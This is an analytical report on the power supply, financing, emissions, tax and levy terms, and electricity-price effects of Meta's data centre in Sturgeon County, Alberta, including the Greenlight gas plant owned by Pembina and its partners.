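Capital Power will provide part of that supply (Capital Power, 2026). Under the contract, Meta will pay separately for capacity, which keeps the power available, and for the energy itself. The company's whole Alberta fleet backs the contract, so the supply does not depend on a single power station. But the contract adds no new generation. *Powering What's Next* (Capital Power, 2026) describes it as a way to turn existing generation into predictable revenue.

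Up to 720 MW of the grid contract has no publicly known supplier. Meta could buy this power at the hourly pool price or through contracts it has not disclosed. The province's estimate of Meta's transmission fees assumes the site will use an average of 873 MW, or 90 per cent of its 970 MW. At that level, Capital Power would cover about 29 per cent of the site's needs.

The shortfall could be much smaller at first, since 250 MW may be enough for the first halls. Meta has not published how quickly its demand will rise, and the prices it will pay Capital Power and Greenlight are not public. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much power the site will buy on the open market early on, where its demand could raise prices for other buyers.

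The province says it "requires large data centres to bring their own power", but Meta's data centre will open before the company's own generation comes online. A delay at the gas plant would not necessarily stop Meta from operating, because the AESO's Phase 1 tests did not require developers to add generation. Meta could keep drawing up to 970 MW from the grid, and Alberta would have to serve that demand from its other plants for longer.

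Once the gas plant is running, it will feed the data centre directly, an arrangement Pembina calls "behind-the-meter". Modern Power Systems reported that Meta has reserved all 932 MW through a tolling agreement, in which a customer pays for a plant's capacity and output, and usually for its fuel. With the plant at full output, a 1,000 MW data centre would need only 68 MW from the grid. Meta could use the rest of its grid connection as backup.

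Capital Power's contract will continue alongside the new plant. The Star's *Meta to build US$9bil Alberta DC, its first in Canada* (2026) describes the contract as covering both the period before Greenlight opens and the next decade. Meta will then have 1,182 MW under contract for a site it describes as 1,000 MW. Meta could use the extra power during maintenance at the gas plant or for the first part of an expansion.

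Meta has also promised to match all of the site's electricity use with clean and renewable energy, which it plans to buy through contracts elsewhere. These purchases can support new wind or solar farms, but they do not change what powers the site. Keith Stewart of Greenpeace Canada told Castaldo that such offsets were "almost always accounting games". David Pickup of the Pembina Institute, an energy think tank, said Alberta and Meta had chosen to "lock in gas today and build renewables later".

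### Construction since July

In mid-September 2026, CTV News reported that construction was "well underway" (Weisberg, 2026, *Construction progress at Meta AI data centre*). The Government of Alberta lists the project as under construction. Clark Builders describes the work as planning, procurement, mobilisation and site preparation, which sounds like an early stage. None of these accounts shows whether the first halls are on schedule for 2028.

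Still, few Canadian projects have come this far. Developers had proposed around 70 data centre projects in Canada since 2024, but only a handful had started construction by July 2026, according to figures from the research company Aterio that Castaldo cites.

### What the computers will do

In its announcement, Meta described the data centre as "optimized for our AI workloads" and said it would support the company's apps and wearable devices. This suggests that at least some of the chips will run AI models for users, but Meta did not specify how much of the site it would use for that and how much for training new models.

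The split could affect Alberta's grid because a company can pause a training run and resume it later, at some cost, while people using an app expect an immediate answer. A site used only for training might therefore be able to reduce its power demand more easily during a cold snap. Meta has not publicly offered to do this.

Meta's announcement also contains no commitment about which country it will store users' data in, and a data centre in Alberta does not by itself keep Canadians' data in Canada. Meta has not promised to reserve any computing power for Canadian companies or researchers. In June 2026 Glubish said that Alberta's new data centres would help build "sovereign compute" and protect Canadian intellectual property. Other projects may do so, but Meta has described this one as a place to run its own AI.

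## The Greenlight gas plant and how investors judged the deal

From the second half of 2030, Meta plans to get most of the data centre's electricity from the Greenlight Electricity Centre, a gas-fired plant that will supply it directly. The plant will cost C$4.6 billion, which the trade press article *Pembina moves forward with $3.2bn Greenlight Electricity Centre* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports as US$3.2 billion. Meta will not own any of the plant but will pay its owners under a long-term contract to keep all of it available. This gives the owners a steady income but leaves them dependent on one customer.

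### How the plant works

Greenlight will be a combined-cycle plant, which produces electricity in two stages from the same fuel. A gas turbine burns natural gas in compressed air, and the hot gases spin a shaft that drives a generator. In a simpler plant, the exhaust would escape at several hundred degrees. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine.

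Pembina (2026) lists two gas turbines and two steam turbines, all from Siemens Energy. This suggests two units of about 466 MW each, so one could run while the other is under maintenance. At full output the plant will need about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day and will turn roughly half of the energy in that gas into electricity.

The gas will come through TC Energy's Nova system and Pembina's Alliance pipeline. Some of it depends on an expansion of Alliance that could carry up to 350 million cubic feet a day to Fort Saskatchewan, according to RBN Energy. In July 2026 Pembina had not committed to building the expansion, which it hoped to open in the last quarter of 2029. A one-year delay could leave Greenlight without part of its planned supply, although Pembina says its gas contracts provide a backup.

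### Who owns it and how they are paying

Pembina, a Calgary company that mainly transports and processes oil and gas, owns 47.5 per cent of Greenlight. Morgan Stanley Infrastructure Partners, a US investment fund, owns another 47.5 per cent, and the Alberta power developer Kineticor owns 5 per cent.

In October 2025, Pembina owned half of the project, and Kineticor and the pension fund manager OPTrust owned the rest, according to Argus Media's *Pembina nears FID for gas-powered AI hub* (2025). Morgan Stanley's fund bought out OPTrust, and Kineticor received its 5 per cent stake when the owners approved the project. Pembina and the Morgan Stanley fund will each pay half the costs, so Kineticor's stake looks like a reward for developing the plant.

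In *A $4.6B power project tied to a Meta-linked Alberta data centre*, Potkins (2026) saw the purchase as a possible sign that global investors were noticing Alberta. But OPTrust sold just before construction, when owners start to face the risk of overruns. Early backers often sell once a project has its permits and a customer, so the sale is weak evidence either way.

The lenders' decision is more informative because their loans are tied to Greenlight itself, which gave them a strong reason to examine the contract with Meta. They agreed to finance about 60 per cent of the cost, or C$2.8 billion. Bennett Jones' *Morgan Stanley Infrastructure Partners Acquires a 47.5% Interest* (2026) reports that the partners completed the financing when the fund bought its stake. Borrowed money will cover spending in 2026 and 2027, and the partners will pay from 2028 to 2030. Pembina expects to contribute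 about C$1 billion of equity.

Pembina also subtracts C$190 million from its investment, which it describes as its share of the proceeds from the land sale to Meta. Because Pembina owned half of the partnership, Meta probably paid closer to C$380 million for the land and its grid connection.

### From turbine reservation to a possible second phase

Greenlight had reserved its turbines by October 2025. At that time Pembina said the investment decision would depend on an energy supply agreement with the customer and on construction contracts. It expected to decide in the first half of 2026, according to The Logic's *Pembina advances power generation project near Edmonton*. The decision came on 2 July, after the project had received all its major regulatory approvals.

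The owners also have approval to double the plant, but they have not announced a customer or a date for the second phase. On a call with analysts on 31 July, Pembina (2026) said it had bought land around the site and was talking to potential customers. Chris Scherman, a Pembina executive, would not give a timetable but suggested that analysts use the AESO's Phase 2 process as a guide.

### What Meta will pay

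A tolling agreement is much like renting a power plant. Meta will make capacity payments to have all 932 MW available, and usage payments to cover fuel, operations and maintenance. The price is private, but Pembina's earnings forecast allows a rough estimate.

Pembina expects its share of Greenlight to earn about C$310 million a year before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. If that is 47.5 per cent of the total, the whole plant will earn about C$650 million a year. Meta's usage payments cover the running costs, so most of these earnings should come from capacity payments.

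If Greenlight ran at full output all year, it would produce 8.16 million MWh, and the capacity payments would come to about C$80 per MWh. At an illustrative gas price of C$2 per gigajoule, fuel would add about C$14, for a total of C$94 before maintenance. By comparison, the average pool price was C$62.78 in 2024 and C$51 in the third quarter of 2025.

On these figures, Meta is paying well above recent market prices. In return, it gets a dedicated supply and protection from higher pool prices if power becomes scarce. The C$94 estimate would be too high if the C$310 million includes income from other sources. Meta may also save some transmission charges because the plant is next door.

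### Who bears the risks

| Risk | Who bears most of it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Higher gas prices | Meta | Meta can run the plant less and buy from the grid, if the contract allows |
| Higher construction costs | The contractors for about 85 per cent of the cost, the owners for the rest | Fixed-price contracts |
| Late opening | The owners, who would earn less, and Meta, which would need other power | Meta's grid contract |
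| Meta's departure | The owners and their lenders | Termination terms, which are not public, and sales to the grid |

The owners estimate that construction will cost about C$4 billion and that interest and other financing costs will make up the remaining C$600 million. Siemens Energy is supplying the turbines at a fixed price. A consortium of the Canadian builder Aecon and the Spanish engineering company Técnicas Reunidas has agreed to a fixed price for engineering and construction.

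About C$600 million of the construction cost remains outside these contracts. If that part ran 20 per cent over budget, the owners would pay another C$120 million, or less than 3 per cent of the total. The fixed-price work still carries some risk, since contractors can usually claim more when the owner changes the design, and a contractor in financial trouble may not finish.

A delay could cost the owners more than a modest budget overrun. They would lose about C$54 million in earnings for each month without Meta's payments, and would still owe interest on their loans. The contractors may owe compensation for a delay they cause, but the owners have not published those terms.

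The owners would lose the most if Meta left or stopped paying. They could sell Greenlight's power to the grid instead, but at a pool price of C$51 per megawatt-hour and a gas price of C$2 per gigajoule, a full year of sales would bring in about C$300 million after fuel costs. That is less than half of what they expect from Meta, and adding 932 MW of supply to the grid could lower the pool price.

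The length of the contract therefore matters a great deal. Commentary on the trading platform Webull gives it as 20 years, but Pembina says only that it is "long-term". Over 20 years the capacity payments would total about C$13 billion, as much as Meta has announced for the data centre. The owners would need about seven years of earnings, before taxes and the loan interest due once the plant is running, to recover its C$4.6 billion cost.

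### How much carbon dioxide it will emit

Greenlight's emissions follow fairly directly from the amount of gas it burns.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gas burned in a year | 150 million cubic feet × 365 days | 54.75 billion cubic feet |
| Carbon dioxide | About 54 kg per thousand cubic feet | About 3 million tonnes |
| Electricity produced | 932 MW × 8,760 hours | 8.16 million MWh |
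| Emissions rate | Carbon dioxide ÷ electricity | About 0.36 tonnes per MWh |

This assumes that the plant runs at full output all year. At 90 per cent of full output, it would emit about 2.7 million tonnes. The Royal Bank of Canada estimates that six gigawatts of gas power would emit 16 million tonnes, which implies about 2.5 million tonnes for a plant of Greenlight's size. Greenlight would emit that much if it ran about 84 per cent of the time. None of these estimates includes methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. Doubling the plant would roughly double its emissions.

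Greenlight's full output would equal about 9 per cent of the electricity Alberta used in 2025. If the province's other power sources emitted an average of 0.36 tonnes per MWh, Greenlight would add about 9 per cent to the power sector's emissions. Wind and solar farms lower that average, and older gas plants raise it.

Greenlight should emit less per MWh than many of those older plants. But it will serve new demand, so its efficiency does not reduce Alberta's total emissions. Until Greenlight opens, the data centre will draw on the grid, where the extra power may come from less efficient plants.

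Alberta's carbon price gives the owners only a small incentive to cut emissions. Under the province's Technology Innovation and Emissions Reduction Regulation, large emitters pay for emissions above a benchmark. The price in 2025 was C$95 a tonne, and under that year's rules the benchmark for electricity was due to fall to about 0.31 tonnes per MWh by 2030. On those terms Greenlight would owe roughly C$40 million a year, compared with about C$280 million if it had to pay for every tonne. Pembina has not said whether Meta would cover the charge.

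The owners have not committed to capturing the plant's carbon dioxide. Pembina describes sending it to the Alberta Carbon Grid, a proposed transport and storage network, as a future opportunity. Premier Danielle Smith partly credited the suspension of federal clean electricity rules for the decision to build the plant.

To address the emissions, Meta has promised to match all of the site's electricity use with clean and renewable energy. Meta would need about 2,700 MW of wind farms, running at an average of 35 per cent of capacity, to match Greenlight's full output. If those farms would not be built without Meta's contracts, they could displace a lot of fossil-fuel power elsewhere.

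Critics such as Keith Stewart of Greenpeace Canada call such offsets accounting games. The criticism is fair if Meta buys credits from existing wind farms, but it goes too far if Meta pays for new ones that nobody else would have built. In either case, Greenlight will burn gas on winter evenings without wind. Outsiders can judge the offsets only if Meta publishes where and when the matching power is produced.

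### Pembina's shares and the brokers

Investors had known about Greenlight since February 2025, and news reports had named Meta as the likely customer that October. Pembina's share price may therefore have already reflected much of the good news before July 2026.

Pembina's shares closed at C$65.82 on 2 July, shortly before the company announced its decision. They closed at C$68.42 on 8 July, when Meta confirmed its role and Pembina (2026) congratulated it. The 4 per cent rise added C$1.5 billion to Pembina's market value, more than the equity it plans to put into the plant. Greenlight may not explain all of the rise, because Pembina was also benefiting from high propane prices and in June had joined a proposed oil pipeline to the West Coast.

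Pembina's shares reached a 52-week high of US$51.56 in New York on 20 July (Griffin, 2026, *Pembina Pipeline (NYSE:PBA) Sets New 52-Week High*), then seem to have levelled off. On 9 November the brokerage Raymond James raised its target price from C$75 to C$76, 11.13 per cent above the share price (Hupp, 2026, *Raymond James Financial Forecasts Strong Price Appreciation for Pembina Pipeline (TSE:PPL) Stock*). That implies a share price of about C$68.39, almost the same as on 8 July.

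Brokers disagreed about Pembina before the investment decision. In May 2026 TD Cowen upgraded the shares to "buy" with a target of C$75, while Wells Fargo kept a "sell" rating and a target of C$55, according to Stock Analysis' *Pembina Pipeline Analyst Ratings* (2026).

Several brokers raised their price targets for Pembina slightly in July. ATB Cormark raised its target from C$70 to C$72 the day after the decision (Williams, 2026, *Pembina Pipeline (TSE:PPL) Price Target Raised to C$72.00*). BMO raised its target from C$68 to C$72 on 31 July but rated the shares only "market perform" (Jones, 2026, *BMO Capital Markets Increases Pembina Pipeline (TSE:PPL) Price Target to C$72.00*).

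Scotiabank raised its price target for Pembina from C$69 to C$73 on 21 July but lowered its rating, according to *Pembina Pipeline (TSE:PPL) Stock Rating Lowered by Scotiabank* (Ryder, 2026). An analyst can think a company is worth more than before and still see less room for its shares to rise, because the price has already gone up.

By 30 August the average target was C$68.86 (Kearing, 2026, *Pembina Pipeline Co. (TSE:PPL) Receives C$68.86 Consensus Target Price from Analysts*). BMO's figures imply a share price of about C$68.59 at the end of July, so brokers on average expected little gain from that price. These targets are forecasts for the whole company, so a C$2 or C$4 change can't be traced to Greenlight alone.

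Greenlight is expected to earn Pembina C$310 million a year, about 7 per cent of the C$4.45 billion to C$4.55 billion the company forecasts for its total 2026 earnings on the same measure. Pembina's C$2.3 billion share of the plant's cost is about 7.4 times that yearly amount. Cam Goldade, Pembina's chief financial officer, said the company's new projects usually cost six to eight times their yearly earnings, so Greenlight is an ordinary investment by that standard, though it brings Pembina into a new business.

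### What analysts asked Pembina

Analysts on the July call mostly asked about what might follow. Jeremy Tonet of JPMorgan asked whether more data centres would cluster near the first, as they have elsewhere, and Theresa Chen of Barclays asked whether later phases would go faster. Scherman was confident about demand but did not announce another contract.

Praneeth Satish of Wells Fargo asked whether future plants would have a similar contract and level of risk. Scherman said Pembina was aiming for long-term, fixed-fee arrangements. Maurice Choy of RBC asked whether Pembina wanted to become a power producer more broadly, and Scherman ruled out "merchant" plants, which sell at market prices without a long-term customer. Avoiding merchant plants protects Pembina's shareholders from swings in the pool price, but it also makes Pembina unlikely to build a second phase until a customer signs a long-term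 contract.

Opinions differ on whether Pembina can comfortably afford its plans. The Webull commentary calls Pembina's debt the biggest risk for shareholders and treats Cedar LNG, a gas export project, as more important in the short term than Greenlight. According to MarketBeat, Pembina's management said in April 2026 that debt would fall relative to earnings "in all cases" and that the company could borrow about C$3 billion more within its limits. Greenlight's heavy use of project loans supports management's view for now, but most of Pembina's own spending on the plant is still to come.

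Pembina's later results had little to do with data centres, since Greenlight will not earn anything from Meta's capacity payments until it opens in 2030. Pembina earned C$570 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from C$286 million a year earlier. Its chief executive, Scott Burrows, said the quarter beat the company's expectations mostly because of Asian propane prices, according to CP24's *Pembina Pipeline reports higher Q3 profit amid elevated propane demand in Asia* (2026). Adjusted earnings were still only US$0.55 per share, below the US$0.68 analysts had forecast, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Pembina Pipeline Q3 2026* (2026).

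### Capital Power, TransAlta and the gas producers

Capital Power is taking less construction risk than Pembina because it will supply Meta from plants it already owns. But if pool prices rise sharply after 2028, Capital Power could earn less on that power than it would have on the open market, depending on the contract's price terms.

TransAlta has no announced contract with Meta, and its own data centre plan is at Keephills. The company could still gain if Meta's demand absorbs some of Alberta's surplus generation and raises pool prices.

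That benefit could be short-lived. Meta may draw heavily on the grid from 2028, but it will need little grid power once Greenlight runs at full output. Investors who buy shares in Alberta's power producers because of Meta alone are betting on roughly one to two and a half years of higher demand, unless Meta expands or other large users arrive.

Greenlight will give gas producers a new local customer, but not a very large one. It will use 150 million cubic feet a day, which is less than 1 per cent of Canada's gas output and less than two-fifths of the roughly 400 million that Cedar LNG will use.

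Gas producers' larger hopes depend on other data centres. If every project in Alberta's connection queue in July 2026 burned gas at Greenlight's rate, they would need more than 3 billion cubic feet a day. According to a Reuters report in Stockwatch's *Globe/wire say Pembina green-lights data centre project* (2026), Canada had nearly 100 planned data centres of 50 MW or more, almost 90 per cent of them in Alberta, but only five in operation. The queue overstates demand, so producers can't count on these sales.

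Pembina can earn money from extra gas production by processing the gas, transporting it and selling the liquids that come out of the same wells. It says these benefits would come on top of Greenlight's C$310 million, but it has not put a figure on them. ATB Capital Markets' *Energy Infrastructure 2026 Outlook* also described Pembina, AltaGas and Keyera as well placed to benefit from western Canadian gas, mainly because of demand for gas exports and for condensate, a light liquid used to thin heavy oil. It treated data centres as a separate opportunity.

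### Meta's spending and the fall in AI shares

For Meta's shareholders, the Alberta project is a small part of the company's total investment. Its announced cost equals 6 to 7 per cent of what Meta expected to invest in 2026 alone, and Greenlight's capacity payments would add about US$460 million a year. Meta can easily afford the project, but the termination terms matter to Greenlight's owners because Meta could also afford to abandon it if its plans changed.

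Doubts about AI spending grew in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent to about 12 per cent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance their AI projects and whether the spending would pay off, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

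On 9 November, Pembina's shares were still at about their early July level. That is reasonable, because the company still earns its money from oil and gas, and the first phase of Greenlight has a contract and financing. Even if AI companies have built too much computing capacity by 2030, Meta would still owe its capacity payments unless the contract excused it.

A second phase is more exposed to a slump because Meta or another company would have to commit to decades of power payments while its investors were questioning how much it spends on AI. Pembina made its optimistic comments about further customers in July, before the sell-off.

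## What Alberta offers, what it charges and what happens to power bills

Alberta's government says it won Meta's investment without paying for it. In *Is Alberta selling out to big tech?*, it promises "No subsidies. No discounted power. No tax holidays. No taxpayer backstop." The claim holds up fairly well for direct payments from the province but is weaker on taxes, and it leaves out what other customers may pay for electricity because of Meta's demand.

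### What Alberta offers instead of cash

| Term | What a data centre gets |
|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | A provincial rate of 8 per cent, or 23 per cent with federal tax |
| Sales tax | No provincial tax on servers or other purchases |
| Property tax | No municipal tax on computing equipment |
| Approvals | Decisions within 120 days for designated projects |
| Concierge team | Staff who help coordinate approvals |
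| Municipal relief | Possible reductions or deferrals of property tax for up to 15 years |

The income tax rates come from KPMG's *Highlights of the 2026 Alberta Budget* (2026). These rates and the lack of a sales tax apply to other large companies too, so neither is a special favour to Meta, but both are worth a lot. A 7 per cent sales tax on C$20 billion of servers, for example, would cost C$1.4 billion. A company saves the same amount in Alberta as it would where a government waives such a tax for data centres, although only the waiver is visibly a subsidy.

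Municipalities can tax a data centre's land, building and power plant, but not its computing equipment, which can be most of the cost, according to Alberta Municipalities' *Property taxes generated from a data centre*. They can also grant temporary tax relief, according to Lexpert's *Alberta government to implement levy framework for large-scale data centres*. Sturgeon County's mayor expects more than C$40 million a year in property tax from the Meta project, so any relief there is probably limited.

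The concierge team works with ministries, regulators, municipalities and Indigenous communities so that one late permit does not hold up the others. BLG notes that the team does not replace formal approvals. Invest Alberta says public agencies also gave Meta market information and introductions. This help takes some public staff time, but most governments do the same for a large investor.

*Temporary Grid Power for Data Centres Will Raise Electricity Bills* (MacPherson, 2026) reported that Export Development Canada, a federal agency, lent the Greenlight plant between C$100 million and C$200 million. The loan is 4 to 7 per cent of the C$2.8 billion the plant's owners are borrowing. The owners have to repay it, and Alberta did not provide it, but it is public money at risk. The Government of Alberta's *Who benefits from data centre development?* therefore goes too far in stating that "Not one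 dollar of public money went in".

The AESO also allocated valuable grid access to developers without charging for it. A future subsidy is possible too. Heer (2026) writes in *About Those Property Taxes* that The Narwhal reported in September 2026 on a leaked cabinet document with possible plans to overhaul the province's gas pipelines and encourage data centre construction. If the province paid for those pipelines, it could no longer say that data centres cover all their own costs.

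### How the terms compare with Indiana's

Meta is also building a one-gigawatt campus in Lebanon, Indiana, near Indianapolis. The Indiana figures below come from CommercialSearch's *Meta Breaks Ground on $10B Indiana Data Center*.

| | Sturgeon County | Lebanon, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | More than C$13 billion | More than US$10 billion (about C$14 billion), including community infrastructure |
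| Peak or total construction jobs | More than 3,000 | More than 4,000 |
| Permanent jobs | About 300 | 300 |
| Local public works | About C$60 million | More than US$120 million (about C$170 million) |
| Community funding | Yearly grants to non-profits | US$1 million a year for 20 years to a local fund |

Meta promised nearly three times as much for public works in Indiana as in Alberta. Some of the Indiana money will pay for water systems that Meta's campus needs, but Alberta still did not get unusually good terms on local infrastructure. Meta has also agreed to pay the full cost of its energy in Indiana, so Alberta is not the only place asking data centres to cover their own costs.

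CommercialSearch's account covers Meta's commitments but not Indiana's tax terms, so it doesn't show which government gave up more revenue. The Government of Alberta says some of its competitors grant exemptions worth billions of dollars. Even if Indiana is one of them, the fair comparison would be between the taxes Meta pays in each place, and Alberta charges no sales tax.

### Who pays the data centre levy

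Alberta created the levy because it expected to collect little from data centres otherwise. Under the province's ordinary rules, they pay little corporate tax, according to the Government of Alberta's consultation page *Data Centre Levy*. Governments elsewhere commonly charge sales or property taxes on the equipment.

The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) applies the levy to data centres with an electricity capacity of 75 MW or more. It combines the capacity of related companies' sites, so an owner can't avoid the levy by splitting one large data centre into several small ones. The "operator", meaning whoever lawfully possesses the equipment, pays the levy, so a company that rents space in someone else's building pays it on its own servers. The levy covers servers, racks, networking equipment and some cooling equipment, but not land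 or buildings. The Act exempts equipment that First Nations and their members own on reserves.

The levy depends on the equipment in place at the end of each calendar year, and operators have 14 months from then to pay. Sources give both 2026 and 2028 as its starting date. Either is reasonable, since the levy first applies on 31 December 2026 and the first payments are due by the end of February 2028. If Meta installs its first servers in the second half of 2028, its first payment will be due by the end of February 2030.

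The 2 per cent rate also applies to only part of the equipment's cost. The Act counts 45 per cent of the original cost of equipment less than four years old, and 15 per cent of the cost of older equipment. A company with C$20 billion of new equipment would owe C$180 million a year at the full rate, not C$400 million. Once all of that equipment was at least four years old, the charge would fall to C$60 million a year.

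### How the power supply changes the rate

The rate depends on where the electricity comes from. The formula is:

**Levy rate = 2% × (ordinary grid power ÷ all power) + 1% × (grid power matched by new generation ÷ all power)**

Power that reaches the data centre without passing through the grid counts in the total but adds nothing to the rate. The Act rounds the result to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. These are the charges on C$20 billion of new equipment:

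| Source of power | Rate | Yearly levy |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants, through the grid | 2.0 per cent | C$180 million |
| New plants, through the grid | 1.0 per cent | C$90 million |
| 932 MW directly from a plant and 68 MW of ordinary grid power | 0.1 per cent | C$9 million |
| Entirely off the grid | 0 per cent | Nothing |

Meta would pay close to the full rate before Greenlight opens, because Capital Power will supply the data centre from existing plants. Once Greenlight supplies the data centre directly, the levy could fall almost to zero. If the same power passed through the public grid instead, the rate would be 1.1 per cent and the charge C$99 million.

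The legislature changed this rule twice in four months. On 9 December 2025, members approved *Amendments to Bill 12* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2025), which set a minimum of 1 per cent for any data centre with a grid connection. *Alberta Advances Regulatory Changes to Facilitate Data Centre Development* (Ignasiak, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) described that version in January. The *Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2026), which received Royal Assent on 26 March (*Bill 17*, 2026), removed the minimum retroactively from 1 January 2026.

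Mason (2026) reported in *Omnibus bill consolidates caregiver supports, adds tourism fee* that Glubish said the change was "not a tax break" but a return to the original policy. The first draft of the law supports his account of the policy's history. But the December version was then law, and under it Meta would have owed C$99 million a year on C$20 billion of new equipment, even with Greenlight running. The March change cut that to C$9 million. It gives data centres a strong reason to buy power directly from a plant next door, and Alberta gives up most of the revenue from those that do.

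### Whether the levy is a deduction or a credit

The government calls the levy "fully deductible" against Alberta corporate income tax, while Rural Municipalities of Alberta's *Data Centre Levy Announcement* describes it as "fully offset". These phrases could mean different things. A deduction from income would save the company only 8 cents of Alberta tax for each dollar of levy, while a credit would reduce the tax itself by the full dollar.

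The Act lets a company subtract the levy from "the tax otherwise payable", which makes it a credit, so "offset" is the clearer word. The province does not refund any unused credit, but the company can carry it forward for seven years.

The next table compares the two treatments for a company that owes a C$180 million levy. It shows the combined levy and Alberta income tax for one year, assuming the company can use the credit that year.

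| Alberta income tax before relief | Total if the levy were deducted from income | Total with the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C$180 million | C$180 million |
| C$50 million | C$215.6 million | C$180 million |
| C$200 million | C$365.6 million | C$200 million |

With the credit, the company pays the larger of the levy and its income tax, so the levy works much like a minimum tax. Glubish described it that way on 30 November 2026, when opposition member Peter Guthrie questioned him in the legislature. Glubish said foreign companies that pay no corporate income tax in Alberta would owe the levy instead, according to Palliser Post's *Alberta minister defends data centre levy as opposition raises cost concerns* (2026).

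A company would need C$2.25 billion of taxable income in Alberta to use a C$180 million credit in full. Ryan, a tax firm, warned that some data centres might never earn enough profit to benefit. That is a real cost for a developer with thin margins, and it explains some of the industry's complaints about the levy, which officials had called a "server tax", according to The Logic. From the public's point of view, the levy is meant to collect money even from companies that report little profit in Alberta, since a multinational can record much of its profit elsewhere.

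The Act allows the finance minister to offer an operator easier terms through an agreement covering up to 25 years. The operator must pay at least as much in total as under the standard formula, but the agreement can set later dates, and the Act does not require interest for the delay. Such a deferral would be a tax benefit, though not a full tax holiday. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, postponing C$180 million by ten years would reduce its cost to about C$110 million in today's money.

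Alberta forecast in its 2026 budget that the levy would raise C$102 million, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta budget includes data centre levy, cybersecurity spending* (2026). Signal49's *Soft Oil Prices Take a Toll on the Books* gives 2028–29 as the levy's first fiscal year. At the full rate, raising C$102 million would require about C$11 billion of new equipment. The province would keep less than C$102 million if the operators later used their credits.

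### What the C$250 million a year contains

The Government of Alberta says Meta's project will bring Albertans about C$250 million a year in royalties, taxes, levies and fees, but most of that amount is not government revenue.

| Part | Yearly amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission fees | C$196.8 million | The AESO, to cover the cost of the grid |
| Property tax | C$40 million or more | Mainly Sturgeon County |
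| Everything else | About C$13 million or less | The province |

The transmission fees are 79 per cent of the total. They help other electricity customers by covering part of the grid's cost, but they do not go into the provincial budget, so the government is wrong to suggest that revenue "on that scale" will help pay for healthcare and education. The government also promises lower transmission bills because of the same fees, so adding that saving to the C$250 million counts the same money twice.

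The mayor's property tax estimate looks reasonable. iNFOnews reported roughly C$3 million to C$6 million a year for each C$1 billion of project cost, which would be C$39 million to C$78 million for the data centre alone. The province also charges non-residential owners an education property tax of C$4.17 per C$1,000 of assessed value. That would add more than C$4 million for each C$1 billion, unless the mayor's figure already includes it.

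The remaining C$13 million has to cover gas royalties, the levy and any provincial income tax. At C$2 per gigajoule, Greenlight would burn about C$115 million of gas a year. At an illustrative rate of 10 per cent, royalties would be about C$11.5 million, nearly all of the C$13 million.

The government's total also seems to combine two different periods. To estimate transmission fees, the government assumes that Meta draws an average of 873 MW from the grid, which is likely only before Greenlight opens. In such a year the levy on C$20 billion of equipment would be about C$180 million, far more than the C$13 million the total leaves for it. After Greenlight opens, the levy could be tiny, but Meta would draw much less from the grid and might pay lower transmission fees. Public revenue could therefore be higher than the government suggests for the first year or two of full operation and lower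 after that.

### How Meta could lower transmission charges

Most of the cost of the transmission system stays the same when another customer connects. In 2025 the AESO's wires cost about C$2,028 million and average load was 10,316 MW, or C$197,000 per megawatt. If Meta added 873 MW and the total cost did not change, the average would fall 7.8 per cent to C$181,000.

The AESO does not divide its costs this simply, but the calculation makes the government's estimated saving of "up to six per cent" plausible. The estimate applies only to the transmission part of a household's bill, according to the Government of Alberta's *Will my power bill go up?*, which lists energy, distribution and fees as the other parts. It also assumes that Meta pays for its own connection, as the province says it will.

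The 6 per cent saving would be less than C$20 a year for an average household, according to the Pembina Institute's *Footing the Bill* (2026). The institute has no connection to Pembina Pipeline. The saving could shrink after 2030 if Meta relies on Greenlight and pays less for the grid.

### Why wholesale prices could rise by more

Until Greenlight opens, Meta's demand on the grid could raise the pool price for every buyer.

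The AESO plans to offer other data centres 1,600 MW of temporary grid power, called bridging. It told MacPherson that this load "is anticipated to increase pool prices while reducing transmission costs". Chris Connoly, an AESO manager, said higher prices would encourage companies to build more generation. Meta's demand will affect the market in the same way, although the AESO was not talking about Meta's contract.

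A small increase in the price of energy would cancel the transmission saving. A household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month, or 7.2 MWh a year, would pay C$20 more a year if the price rose by C$2.78 per MWh, about 5 per cent of the average pool price in the third quarter of 2025. Across all the electricity Alberta used in 2025, the same increase would cost about C$250 million, as much as the government's estimate of the project's total yearly benefits. The actual cost to buyers would be lower because some large users generate their own power or have fixed prices, and Alberta's power producers would receive much of the money.

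The Pembina Institute expects a far larger increase. It estimates that the average household will pay an extra C$267 to C$462 a year from 2027 to 2031 because of Meta's data centre, even though it accepts the 6 per cent saving on transmission. In its release *New Meta data centre could add up to $460 a year* (2026), the institute blames rules that let data centres connect before their own generation is running. Meta's case differs slightly because its grid contract came from Phase 1, which did not require new generation.

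For a household using 7.2 MWh a year, the institute's range implies that energy prices would be C$37 to C$64 per MWh higher on average over the five years. But Meta does not expect to draw power until the second half of 2028, and Greenlight should ease pressure on the market from late 2030. If nearly all of the increase came between those dates, prices would have to be at least C$74 to C$128 per MWh higher during that period. Starting from C$51, they would reach about C$125 to C$179, compared with an average of C$133.63 in 2023.

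Alberta has had prices like that recently, so the estimate is possible, but it looks high for one data centre, especially if Meta fills its halls gradually. Retailers could spread the effect over more years by raising their fixed rates before Meta arrives, and other data centres could push prices up further. According to a Canada's National Observer investigation quoted by MacPherson, some power companies expect data centres in general to triple Alberta's prices.

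Evidence from the United States also points towards higher prices. Edgardo Sepulveda's *Alberta's Electricity Deregulation and Data Centre Gamble* (Perspectives Journal, 2026) cites new research that found the largest price increases among privately owned utilities in deregulated regions, which he considers the closest match to Alberta. The comparison supports the direction of the Pembina Institute's estimate but can't confirm the amount, which depends on how much spare generation Alberta has when Meta connects.

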